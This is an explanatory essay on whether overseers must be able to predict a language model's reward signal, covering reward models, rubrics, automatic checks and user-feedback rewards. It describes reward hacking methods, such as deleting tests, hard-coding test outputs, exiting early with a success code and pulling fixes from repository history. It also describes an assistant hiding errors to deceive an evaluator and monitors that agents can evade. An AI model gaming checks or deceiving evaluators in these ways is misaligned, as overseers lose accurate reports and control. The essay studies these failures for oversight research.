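# Whether people must be able to predict an AI's reward signal in order to oversee it

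## Reward signals, and why people might need to predict them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts and making higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models apply it late in training, once a model can already write fluent text and follow instructions, and it strongly influences how the finished model behaves. The score is called the reward signal. It may come from a neural network, a written checklist, a piece of code or users' clicks, and it usually stands in for something the developers want but cannot measure directly. An overseer is a person responsible for noticing and correcting faults in that signal or in the model that trains on it. Researchers have often raised the question of whether overseers can do that job without being able to predict how the signal will score an output, but they have seldom tested it.

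### The training loop

In each round of training, the model, called the policy, receives a prompt and produces one or more responses by random sampling, so the same prompt can yield different texts. The reward signal gives each response a score, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training of ChatGPT this way. Many current algorithms compare each score with the average for the group. For example, if four responses to one prompt score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.5, so the last response becomes more probable and the two lowest become less probable. The process repeats with new prompts for thousands of rounds.

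Developers usually add a brake. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the quantity that training tries to increase as

$$U(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{c}\, r(x,y) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

Here *r(x, y)* is the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, and the second term measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as. The larger the constant *c*, the less drift a given gain in reward can offset.

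Usually the policy gets one score for a whole response, even one of six hundred words, and the score doesn't show which sentence earned it. Training also acts only on responses the policy samples. Clay and colleagues rewarded several models for producing one film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably after a plateau of about 40 steps, while a smaller one that began near 0.5% never learned it. Similarly, a fault in a reward signal can have no effect until the policy samples a response that triggers it.

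### Four sources of reward

**Reward models.** A reward model is a neural network that gives a response a score after training on preferences. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the network learns to score the chosen response above the rejected one. The standard recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out step by step, borrows a statistical model of paired comparisons named after Bradley and Terry. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

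$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(y_c \mid x) - r_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training subtracts the score of the response the annotator rejected from the score of the one the annotator chose, converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and penalizes the network by the negative logarithm of that probability. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. If the rejected response scores 2 points higher, the penalty is 2.13.

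The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, and as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. A score of 4.1 therefore means very little on its own. Comparing scores across prompts is also risky, since the annotators only compared responses to the same prompt. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how Meta trained chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, reports that longer conversations received systematically lower scores, so a low average score was a poor guide to which prompts were hard.

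An overseer who opens a reward model finds its weights, typically billions of them, and a bare score for each response. Most tools for tracing the inner workings of language models end at the step where the network picks a word. A reward model has no such step because it outputs a single number, so *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, adapts the tools. *SAFER* (2025) describes earlier methods as leaving the features behind the scores opaque. The overseer can also read the preference pairs and the annotators' instructions that went into training, but they don't show which regularities the network learned. Some developers use a language model instead of people to choose between the responses, and the reward model then inherits that model's blind spots as well.

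A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring a response. The idea comes from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines rubrics for language models by four properties: the criteria are in plain language, they have an explicit structure, they divide into independent units, and a second evaluator can check each one and get the same result. A language model, called the grader, applies the rubric, and a formula combines its verdicts into one number.

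An overseer can read the whole rubric, but how much that helps depends on the criterion. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. One criterion requires exactly five artifacts, and another requires that the response convey "a sense of intrigue and mystery". Both are tagged as hard rules. Anyone can predict that a list of four would fail the first, but two careful readers could easily disagree about the second, and training uses the grader's judgment. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) identifies this strong dependence on the grader as the drawback of extending rubrics to open-ended tasks. The number of rubrics is also a problem, because developers generally have a language model write a separate one for each prompt. A training set of fifty thousand prompts would come with fifty thousand rubrics, and it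 is hard to imagine anyone reading them all.

**Automatic checks.** In mathematics and programming, a short program can often score the AI's work. It compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the submitted code against unit tests, small programs that give the code an input and check the output. One of Clay and colleagues' tasks is to find how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. In its simplest form, the reward is 1 if the extracted answer is 117, and 0 otherwise.

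An overseer can read the code of an automatic check and work out the score by hand. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes such checks as transparent but useful only where a verifiable right answer exists. They are also narrow, so a response that guesses the correct answer, 117, and invents a derivation earns the same score of 1 as an honest proof. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the example of language models that passed unit tests by writing the expected outputs straight into the program. So an overseer may be able to predict every score from an automatic check and still overlook a response that nobody thought to ask about.

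Companies also collect signals from people using the product: a thumbs-up, a heart, or whether they continued the conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used "Love" reactions from Meta's AI assistant. Users leave one on roughly 0.1% of messages, too few to score responses directly, so the team trained a classifier on a million examples to estimate the probability that a response would get one. Someone overseeing this signal can inspect the aggregated reactions and the classifier, which is itself a neural network.

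Across ten versions of the assistant, the classifier's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions among real users. When the team then trained a model on the score, Love reactions rose by 28% in the most aggressive setting, but helpfulness and safety scores fell, and optimising too hard for the signal produced repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The correlation was good evidence of how users would react to a whole model, but it didn't show which phrases could raise the score of a single response. The CharacterFlywheel team later traced several such quirks to user habits. People tend to skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question and to give one at the end of a chat, when pleasantries are common, so classifiers trained on thumbs favoured long answers and flattery. The team stopped using these signals as direct rewards.

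In practice, developers combine reward signals from several sources. OpenAI writes that the set of signals and their relative weights shape the behaviour that training produces. In 2025 it withdrew an update that flattered users, and it believes that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped to weaken the main one. Someone who understands each signal may still be unable to predict which of two responses the combination will rank higher.

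### When the signal rewards the wrong thing

A reward signal is misspecified when it differs systematically from the intended standard, which is what the designers want rewarded. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by checking whether the signal ranks outputs in the same order as the true objective would. If it does not, the signal is misspecified. This test suits signals whose absolute values mean little.

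In a hypothetical case, a housing charity trains an assistant to give tenants correct advice. Annotators tended to choose answers that cited a statute, because careful answers usually did, and a reward model was trained on their choices. A tenant asks when the landlord must return a deposit. One response gives the right deadline in plain words and scores 1.2. Another gives the wrong deadline, cites a section of the housing act that does not exist, and scores 2.0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that 0.8 gap corresponds to a predicted 69% probability that an annotator would choose the false answer. The reward model was therefore misspecified before the assistant's training began.

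During training, responses with section numbers keep scoring higher than those without them, and after thousands of rounds nearly every answer has one, real or made up. This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward in ways that depart from the intended standard. Some theorists reserve the term for cases where optimising the signal makes expected performance on the true objective strictly worse. Wang and colleagues connect reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, higher scores go with better answers. Later, the policy produces kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, and superficial marks of quality come to dominate the score.

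On the charity's dashboard, average reward has gone up throughout. It would have gone up if the advice had improved, too.

### The claim and where it comes from

The argument for predictability rests mostly on that last point. Predictability here means how accurately a given person can say in advance how the signal will score or rank given outputs. The claim is that overseers who cannot predict the scores cannot tell a fault from normal operation, because a score can look wrong only to someone who expected a different one. A person with no expectation would see nothing wrong with the 2.0 for the invented statute or the 1.2 for the correct answer. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI illustrates the worry when it admits that it "unknowingly" gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, comes close to the claim with the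 maxim "A reward you can't inspect is a reward you can't trust". However, it recommends that developers log every response and audit the behaviour itself, which doesn't require predicting any score. The obvious point of dispute is whether that is enough.

People are often poor judges of an AI's behaviour. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

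The idea that understanding a system means being able to predict it is older than language-model training. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called a model simulatable if a person could take its inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind a prediction. No large network meets that standard, and Lipton added that a long enough list of rules also fails, so a rubric with many items may fail too. Later researchers dropped the requirement for hand calculation and asked only whether people could predict the output correctly. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) recounts this history, including the distinction between forward simulation, where a person predicts the output for a given input, and counterfactual simulation, where a person sees one input with its output and predicts what happens after the input is changed. *Evaluating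 Explainable AI* (2020) ran both kinds of test on people and found that how highly they rated an explanation did not indicate whether it helped them predict, which suggests that feeling one understands a system is weak evidence of being able to predict it.

The other source of this idea is the effort to audit learned reward functions directly. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) believed that their paper, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, was the first to apply neural-network interpretability methods to such functions. They argued that a goal is often simpler than the means of reaching it. For example, a passenger can predict that the driver will arrive at the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. If so, a fault may be easier to find in the reward function than in the policy, and an auditor could find it before training a policy.

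Their clearest case used a tiny grid in which an agent should reach a goal square. They trained a network to reproduce the true reward, which was 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and its outputs matched on ordinary data. Maps of which pixels affected the output suggested that the network had instead learned to give 0 if a goal square is visible and 1 if none is. This rule fits ordinary data because an agent standing on the goal hides it. To check, they built inputs by hand. The network gave nearly 1 when they deleted the goal from the picture, and nearly 0 when there were two goals and the agent stood on one of them. Anyone predicting scores from the intended rule would have been wrong both times. Yet policies trained on this faulty reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even with a second goal in the grid. A mistaken forecast therefore shows that the signal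 differs from what the overseer believed, but not that the difference will matter to the policy.

Michaud and colleagues were experts examining a reward they had built themselves, and they did not test whether anyone else could predict it. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) proposed measures of how well people understand a reward function and planned an experiment with human subjects. The planned experiment covered only linear functions, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. Few studies appear to have tested people directly on the far larger reward models used to train language models.

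## What has to be predictable, and whether oversight depends on it

The claim that overseers must be able to predict the reward could mean that they must predict the score of a single response, which of two responses will score higher, or how the policy will behave after training. A person can be good at predicting one of these and poor at predicting the others.

### Scores, rankings and trained behaviour

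It is reasonable to ask people to predict the exact score an automatic check will give, since they can work it out from the code. Asking for a reward model's exact score makes little sense, because an overseer who guesses 4.1 when the model gives 2.6 may understand the model perfectly well except for where zero falls on its scale.

A fairer test is whether people can predict which of two responses to the same prompt will score higher. This is close to what training uses, but it differs when the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. If four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the third is exactly average, so training doesn't push its probability up or down. If the best response had scored 0.6 instead, the order would be the same, but the average would drop to 0.425 and training would reinforce the 0.5 response. An overseer can therefore rank all four correctly and still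 be wrong about which ones training reinforces.

People most want to know what behaviour training will produce, and that is the hardest thing to predict. *SimHack* (2026) tries to forecast, before a run begins, the first training step at which at least half of a policy's sampled responses will exploit the reward. Knowing the starting model, including how often it already hacks, was not enough to predict this step. The onset also depended on several parts of the training recipe, and because sampling is random, two runs of the same recipe could differ. *SimHack* therefore forecasts a spread of possible onset times. It can also draw on earlier reference runs, so it has much more information than an overseer who has only read the rubric.

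Good predictions of scores don't guarantee good predictions of behaviour. For example, the faulty reward in Michaud and colleagues' grid experiment did little harm to the policies trained on it. People can also predict behaviour without being able to predict scores. Someone who knows that users like a warm goodbye might predict that a chatbot trained on their reactions will start to gush, without knowing how the classifier would score any particular message.

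### Predicting what should happen and predicting what will

It also matters what the overseer bases her prediction on. The housing charity's reward model scored a false answer with an invented citation above a correct one in plain words. An overseer who based her prediction on what the charity wants would expect the correct answer to score higher, and her surprise when it didn't would point to a possible fault. A colleague who had studied the model for a month and knew that it favours section numbers would predict the result correctly, so it wouldn't surprise him. He would recognise it as a fault only if he compared it with what the charity wants.

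This makes a single accuracy figure hard to interpret. Suppose the signal ranks 5% of pairs wrongly. Someone who applied the intended standard perfectly would predict 95% of the rankings, and each miss would be an error in the signal. Someone who had learned the signal perfectly would predict 100%. If an overseer's accuracy climbs from 95% to 100% over a few months, she may have learned what is wrong with the signal, or she may just have got used to it. Asking her separately which response is better and which will score higher would show which had happened.

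### How many surprises are real faults

An overseer's surprise is useful only if it points to a fault reasonably often. Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 pairs of responses and gets 50 wrong by the intended standard. An overseer who predicts each ranking from that standard is surprised by all 50 errors, but she also mispredicts some of the 950 correct rankings, and those surprise her too.

If she predicts the sound pairs with 95% accuracy, she has about 48 false surprises to go with the 50 real ones, so about half of her surprises are faults. At 65% accuracy she has about 333 false surprises, and only 13% of the total are faults. In general,

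$$\text{share of surprises that are faults} = \frac{f\,d}{f\,d + (1-f)(1-a)}$$

where *f* is the share of pairs that the signal ranks wrongly, *d* is the share of those that surprise the overseer, and *a* is her accuracy on the sound pairs.

The 65% is a guess based on how often annotators agree. Casper and colleagues cite three projects in which annotators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. An overseer who predicts a reward model by consulting her own preferences might do about as well as one annotator predicting another. Experiments are needed to measure how accurately people predict reward models.

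The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Surprises that are faults, at 95% accuracy | At 65% accuracy | Faults that pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 faults, all surprising | 51% | 13% | none |
| 50 faults, and she judges faulty pairs no better than sound ones | 50% | 9% | 2.5 at 95%, 17.5 at 65%, on average |
| 50 faults, half of them surprising | 34% | 7% | 25 |
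| 10 faults, all surprising | 17% | 3% | none |

The assumption that every fault surprises her is optimistic, especially at 65% accuracy. If she can identify the better response in only 65% of sound pairs, she will probably do no better on the faulty ones. She would then notice 32 or 33 of the 50 faults, and the rest would look normal.

The problem is worse if she shares the annotators' blind spots, because the reward model learned from their ratings. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a forum discussion, describes how training could make this more common. Raters penalise the misrepresentations they catch and reward the ones they miss, so the policy learns to produce the ones they miss. The faults left late in training would then be those least likely to surprise anyone.

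Rare faults are also hard to find this way. If the signal ranks only 1% of pairs wrongly and an overseer is 95% accurate, about five in six of her surprises will come from her own mistakes. She would need to be about 99% accurate for half of them to come from faults in the signal.

Misspecification is systematic, so faulty pairs tend to have something in common, which helps the overseer find them. Suppose the winning response cites a section number in all 50 faulty pairs and in 10% of the sound ones. For the overseer with 65% accuracy, section numbers would appear in about 22% of the surprises, against 10% of the pairs she predicted correctly. She could find that pattern by sorting her surprises, even though seven in eight of them are her own mistakes. She would still have to think of sorting by section numbers, and to recognise a made-up one when she looked it up.

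### Finding faults without predicting scores

Overseers can also examine what the trained model does, without predicting a score. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training coding agents to fix real bugs from GitHub, the site where programmers share code, with tests as the reward. An automated review checked the record of each attempt, including the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and its network use. In about 4% of attempts, the agent had retrieved material from the existing solution. Those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

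The team added a monitor for such behaviour and a judge that filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or tests that did not match the instructions. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks that agents solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. This is strong evidence that oversight is possible without prediction, since nobody had to say in advance how any patch would score.

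The reviewing did require a clear idea of what counts as honest debugging, though. It also required some prediction, because the judge had to work out what each set of tests would accept. Its best F1 score against human labels, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 81 out of 100 on that question and 95 on whether the instructions were clear. Because software did this work, the result is about what automated oversight can find, which may differ from what people would find.

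Bad outcomes can also reveal faults. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues describe advertising systems that show popular ads in larger type, which makes those ads more popular still. A company can catch an obviously broken loop in testing, or replace the system when results are bad, and lose only some revenue. Amodei and colleagues also suggest trip wires, which are plausible vulnerabilities that developers deliberately leave in place so they can stop the agent if it exploits one. Neither method requires anyone to predict the agent's reward. However, they warn that such problems often go undetected inside a larger system, and that a capable agent might recognize a trip wire.

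Checks on behaviour can also miss problems. Developers usually judge a reward model indirectly, by training a policy on it and asking people whether they like the results. As Casper and colleagues point out, human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so the two tend to fail together. Annotators who were impressed by section numbers when comparing answers for the charity will probably be impressed by them again when evaluating the finished assistant. Held-out evaluations, which use prompts that the policy did not train on, help only if they measure what went wrong. A housing lawyer who looked up every citation would find the problem at once, but a test of tone or helpfulness might show an improvement.

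Even when an evaluation finds bad behaviour, it may not show the cause. Casper and colleagues note that a policy can perform badly in use even if every reward it received in training was correct, because it learned a wrong goal that coincided with the right one in the training situations. An overseer who assumed that the reward had caused the behaviour would then be fixing the wrong thing.

Some developers monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compared models trained on a true reward with models trained on a misspecified one, which in the coding task rewarded models even if they passed only some of the tests. The misspecified reward made the written reasoning less useful for spotting hacks. This weakens the argument that monitoring can replace prediction, because monitoring got worse when the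 reward was misspecified, which is when overseers would need it.

The other weakness is that by the time a fault shows in behaviour, training has already reinforced it. Casper and colleagues describe how features that a reward model overrates become more common in the policy's responses while underrated ones disappear, and feedback can't easily correct the error once the policy stops producing alternatives. At the housing charity, annotators can't prefer a plain answer to one full of section numbers if the assistant no longer writes plain answers. Penalties may not fix the problem either. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found that when developers penalised the hacks they could detect, policies moved to others that the developers couldn't detect. Some faults have been discovered only after release, when users had already encountered them.

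### A predictable reward can still go wrong

A unit-test reward is about as predictable as a reward can be, because an experienced programmer who is given a patch and a set of tests can say whether the patch will pass, if need be by running the tests. Policies hack that reward anyway. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists known methods, such as deleting the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a status code that means success. The programmer would have predicted the full reward for the program that exits early if somebody had shown it to her and explained how the tests report their results, but nobody had thought of that program.

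The way developers build these tasks also leaves shortcuts for agents. Developers usually copy a project's whole repository and reset it to the moment before someone fixed the bug, but the fix may still be in the project's history, where an agent can look it up. The Qwen team had foreseen this, so it removed later commits and switched off network access for tasks that did not need it. After that, agents that searched the project's history passed the tests slightly less often than average, while agents that retrieved solution material by other routes still did better. *The Verification Horizon* concludes that counterexamples to a reward are "hard to predict or enumerate", and that developers have to keep revising the reward as the policy improves.

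Reward hacks are hard to anticipate partly because predicting a score starts from a given response, while training searches a great many responses for ones that score highly. To anticipate hacks, an overseer would also have to search for responses that could earn a high score without deserving it. Michaud and colleagues did this on a small scale with their hand-built pictures. The possible programs are endless, so even a very good search of them will be incomplete.

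*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper, shows that seemingly natural ways to simplify a reward often fail to rule out hacking. Suppose the charity values a correct deadline at 3 points, an explanation of the exceptions at 2, and details of where to get help at 2, but rewards only the deadline to keep things simple. An answer that gives only the deadline is worth 3 points to the charity, while one that omits it but covers the exceptions and the help is worth 4. Anyone could predict that the simple reward would rank the first answer higher, but predicting this would not improve the ranking.

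*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), a blog post, argues that almost no interesting reward is perfectly specified. Even "win this game of Go" depends on a computer that a player could in theory tamper with. But the post accepts that tampering can be so remote from ordinary play that training will effectively never find it. In practice, an overseer can work with a flawed reward, but she needs to know whether this policy is likely to reach the flaws. A list of correctly predicted scores is weak evidence about that.

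### Outputs that people misjudge

Often the overseer can't tell a good output from a bad one, though she could in the cases so far. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, and they rewarded it anyway because it looked the same on video.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of such cases. The evaluator sees only part of what the AI did and fills in the rest from her beliefs. The value that training learns from her feedback is

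$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

Here *s* is what really happened, *O(s)* is what the evaluator saw, *B* gives the probability she assigns to each possible explanation *s′*, and *G* gives the true value of each explanation.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs two pieces of software and the evaluator reads the log. The assistant can hide error messages, so an empty log may mean that it never tried to install the second piece, or that it tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. If the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure, she values it at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. A hidden failure therefore scores −0.6 and a visible one −5, although the hidden failure is worse. She would have to put the chance above 83% for hiding the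 error to score lower than showing it.

This case counts against the claim that predictability protects overseers. The evaluator would correctly predict the reward for an empty log, since the reward copies her own judgement. None of the faults would surprise her, and *d* would be zero in the formula for surprises. The policy could still learn to deceive her even if she predicted every reward correctly.

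Lang and colleagues prove that, in their model, if training on partial observations produces a policy that is not truly the best, that policy has at least one of two faults. The first, deceptive inflation, is making the evaluator overestimate the policy more than she would overestimate the best one. The second, overjustification, is giving up real value to correct her underestimates. For example, an assistant overjustifies if it prints pages of unwanted log messages to convince a sceptical evaluator that an installation worked.

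In theory, an evaluator who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would give correct feedback without looking at anything, because she could calculate how well the policy does on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. It shows that predicting behaviour could make up for not seeing it, but an overseer with that ability would hardly need a reward to know how well the policy was doing.

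A more practical idea is to model what the evaluator believes and interpret her feedback accordingly. In four toy cases with a simulated evaluator, this method found the best policy three times, while standard training never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) extend the approach to evaluators who see everything but misunderstand some of it. They assume people judge an output by its features, such as whether code is valid, simple or vulnerable to attack. The true value of an output is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the evaluator cares about it. Her feedback applies the same weights to the features she believes the output has.

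In their coding example, an evaluator scores four blocks of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Suppose she gives that block 3 points for being valid. We can infer from her scores for the other blocks how much she cares about syntax errors, simplicity and validity, but we can't infer how she values vulnerabilities. A reward that subtracts 4 points for a vulnerability fits her scores exactly as well as one that adds 4. If she then gives −1 to a fifth block, which is valid but has a vulnerability she notices, the vulnerability must be worth −4, since validity is worth 3. That one detected case is enough to recover the right reward, even though she still misjudges the earlier block.

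The recovery works only if the learning system knows what she believed about each block and evaluators notice each harmful feature at least some of the time. Lang and Forré suggest using a language model to represent those beliefs, perhaps by prompting it to think like a typical evaluator, and they call this the most speculative part of their proposal. The work is theoretical and includes no tests with people. If it is right, overseers of hard tasks would do better to predict what evaluators will overlook than the resulting scores.

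Correct scores throughout training would not remove the problem completely. Suppose engineers train a model to say whether code is correct, and every label they give is right. A model that reports the truth and a model that reports what an engineer would say both earn full reward. They differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineers to see, which was not in the training data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training which depends only on behaviour, and has no preference among equally capable models, may produce either one. The paper also shows that if the engineers make mistakes in training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, every sufficiently capable model will say what the engineers would believe.

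In the proof, a capable model is one that acts optimally under any change of conditions, which no real system does. Real training methods may also be more likely to produce one kind of model than the other. Still, the argument shows why an overseer could predict every score in a training run without knowing what the policy will do with harder questions.

### The weaker claim that survives

A weaker version of the claim holds up. Overseers need to know which features of a response raise the reward, well enough to predict which way training will push the policy, but they don't need to predict every score. They also need an independent way to judge whether that direction is right. At the housing charity, it would be enough to know that section numbers raise the reward and to have a lawyer check whether the sections exist. Someone could do both before the assistant's training began, when monitoring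 its behaviour could not yet reveal the fault. Few researchers seem to have tested whether people who are better at predicting a reward model catch more of its faults, so the case for this version rests mainly on argument.

Prediction improves oversight only to the extent that it catches faults that other checks miss. Casper and colleagues recommend several layers of protection that fail in different ways. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30% of faults and prediction misses 50%. If the misses are unrelated, 15% of faults escape both. If prediction misses every fault that the tests miss, perhaps because the same people do both jobs and have the same blind spots in each, 30% still escape and prediction has only taken up time.

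*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, examines what evidence makes a reward trustworthy once a policy is optimising for it. An overseer's accurate predictions of the reward can be part of that evidence, but their value depends on which responses they cover. Predictions for ordinary responses from before training reveal little about the strange ones that a policy may find later. Predictions for responses from late in training, or for responses designed to score well without deserving it, would be much better evidence.

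## How to test whether people can predict a reward

In a prediction test, an experimenter shows people pairs of responses to the same prompt, asks which response in each pair will score higher, and compares their answers with the actual scores. The test is easy to run, but it is harder to choose informative pairs and to separate people's knowledge of the reward signal from their knowledge of good answers.

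The method comes from research on explaining classifiers. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed forward and counterfactual simulation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In their counterfactual task, people would say what to change in an input to get a different output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* instead asked people to predict the output for inputs the researchers had already edited, because such predictions are easier to collect in large numbers.

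### Who makes the predictions

The person who wrote a rubric, an outside auditor and a layperson may differ widely in how well they predict the reward on the same pairs. The writer knows what she meant by each criterion, which can mislead her. If she wrote "cites the relevant law", she will picture a real law, while the grader may accept any section number. An outside auditor has only the text, so her results better show how much a reader can learn from the rubric. Laypeople's results show how well people can predict the reward with ordinary judgement. If they predict as well as the auditor, her expertise isn't helping her predict.

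Doshi-Velez and Kim think that testing experts on their real task gives the strongest evidence, ahead of testing laypeople on a simplified one. By that standard, even an auditor predicting scores is doing a simplified task, because her real job is to find faults. At the end of the session, each person should therefore say what she thinks the signal gets wrong. The experimenter could then check whether the better predictors find more real faults, which is evidence the case for predictability lacks.

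Existing experiments have mostly used students. *Evaluating Explainable AI* tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and screened them for understanding of the task. For *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) recruited 28 student volunteers, two of whom had in-depth knowledge of explainable AI. Professional auditors might do better or worse than students.

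### What they see

Predictors may see only the prompt and the two responses, or they may also get the rubric, an explanation of the signal, or some scored responses. To test whether one of these additions helps, the experimenter needs to compare people who got it with people who did not.

In the forward test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, participants studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. The paper attributes any improvement to the explanations, but participants had also seen the examples a second time, so a safer design would include a control group that does both rounds without explanations. Participants could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. An overseer would normally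 have the rubric in front of her, so participants in a test of rubrics should too.

The responses that people see explained or scored must be different from the ones they predict. Otherwise they can simply remember the result.

### Which pairs to show them

Testing people on random pairs of ordinary responses shows how well they predict typical scores. The signal will rank most of these pairs as the designers would want, and in many of them one response will be obviously better.

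A contrast pair consists of two responses edited to differ in only one feature. For the housing charity, a pair could be the same advice about a deposit with and without a section number. Such pairs test whether a person knows how one feature affects the score, but not whether she knows how features combine. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to single edits in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, and add that artificial edits can produce incoherent inputs. They instead paired real records, such as descriptions of patients, that differed in at most two features. This is harder with free text, though an experimenter could search a large pool of responses for near matches.

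The third source is a policy that has already trained on the signal, perhaps in a short trial run. Its responses contain features it learned because they raise the score, including ones nobody would have thought to put in a contrast pair.

The choice of test items can affect accuracy more than what the predictors are told. Hong and Roth's participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up. They were right 82% of the time when the follow-up only changed the strength of a word, such as "all" to "some", but 36% of the time, worse than guessing, when it reversed an assumption behind the original question. Seeing GPT-4's explanation raised their overall accuracy by 2 points. An average over such different items depends mostly on how many of each kind the experimenter included.

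Experimenters can also ask people to write a response that will score highly. This is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual task, and it makes people search for high scores, as training does. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* proposes a measure for it:

$$\text{BD} = 1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*)}$$

Here *R(ξ\*)* is the reward for the best possible behaviour and *R(ξᴴ)* is the reward for what the person produced. If the best behaviour earns 10 and hers earns 8, she scores 0.8. This measure doesn't work for a reward model, because adding 10 to every reward would raise her score to 0.9 without changing how the responses rank. A better measure for a reward model is the share of the policy's own responses that score lower than hers. If her response beats most of them but a housing lawyer says it is bad advice, she has found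 a way to hack the reward.

### Recording and scoring the predictions

Predictors should answer every pair and say how confident they are, from 50% for a pure guess to 100%. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), annotators instead judged whether an explanation logically implied an answer, and marked the question as impossible to simulate if it did not. The paper used this method because people's common sense differs, which leads them to different predictions. The share of pairs for which a rubric implies an answer is also worth measuring. But leaving the other pairs out of the accuracy figure would make a vague rubric look better than it is, because people would be answering only the easy ones.

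**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of pairs for which the person picked the higher-scoring response. Guessing gives 50%. Rubrics and automatic checks often give two responses the same score, so the experimenter should either offer "same score" as an answer or leave out ties and report how many there were.

**Rank correlation** suits a test in which people rank several responses. Spearman's version is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal. With four responses, swapping the top two gives 0.8, and swapping the best with the worst gives −0.8. The experimenter should calculate it separately for each prompt and then average the results, because a reward model's scores aren't comparable across prompts.

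The Brier score measures whether people's confidence is justified:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A person's Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all pairs, where *p* is the probability she gave that the response she chose would get the higher reward, and *o* is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and saying 50% every time gives 0.25. Someone who is right on 75% of pairs scores 0.19 if she always says 75%, and 0.21 if she always says 90%.

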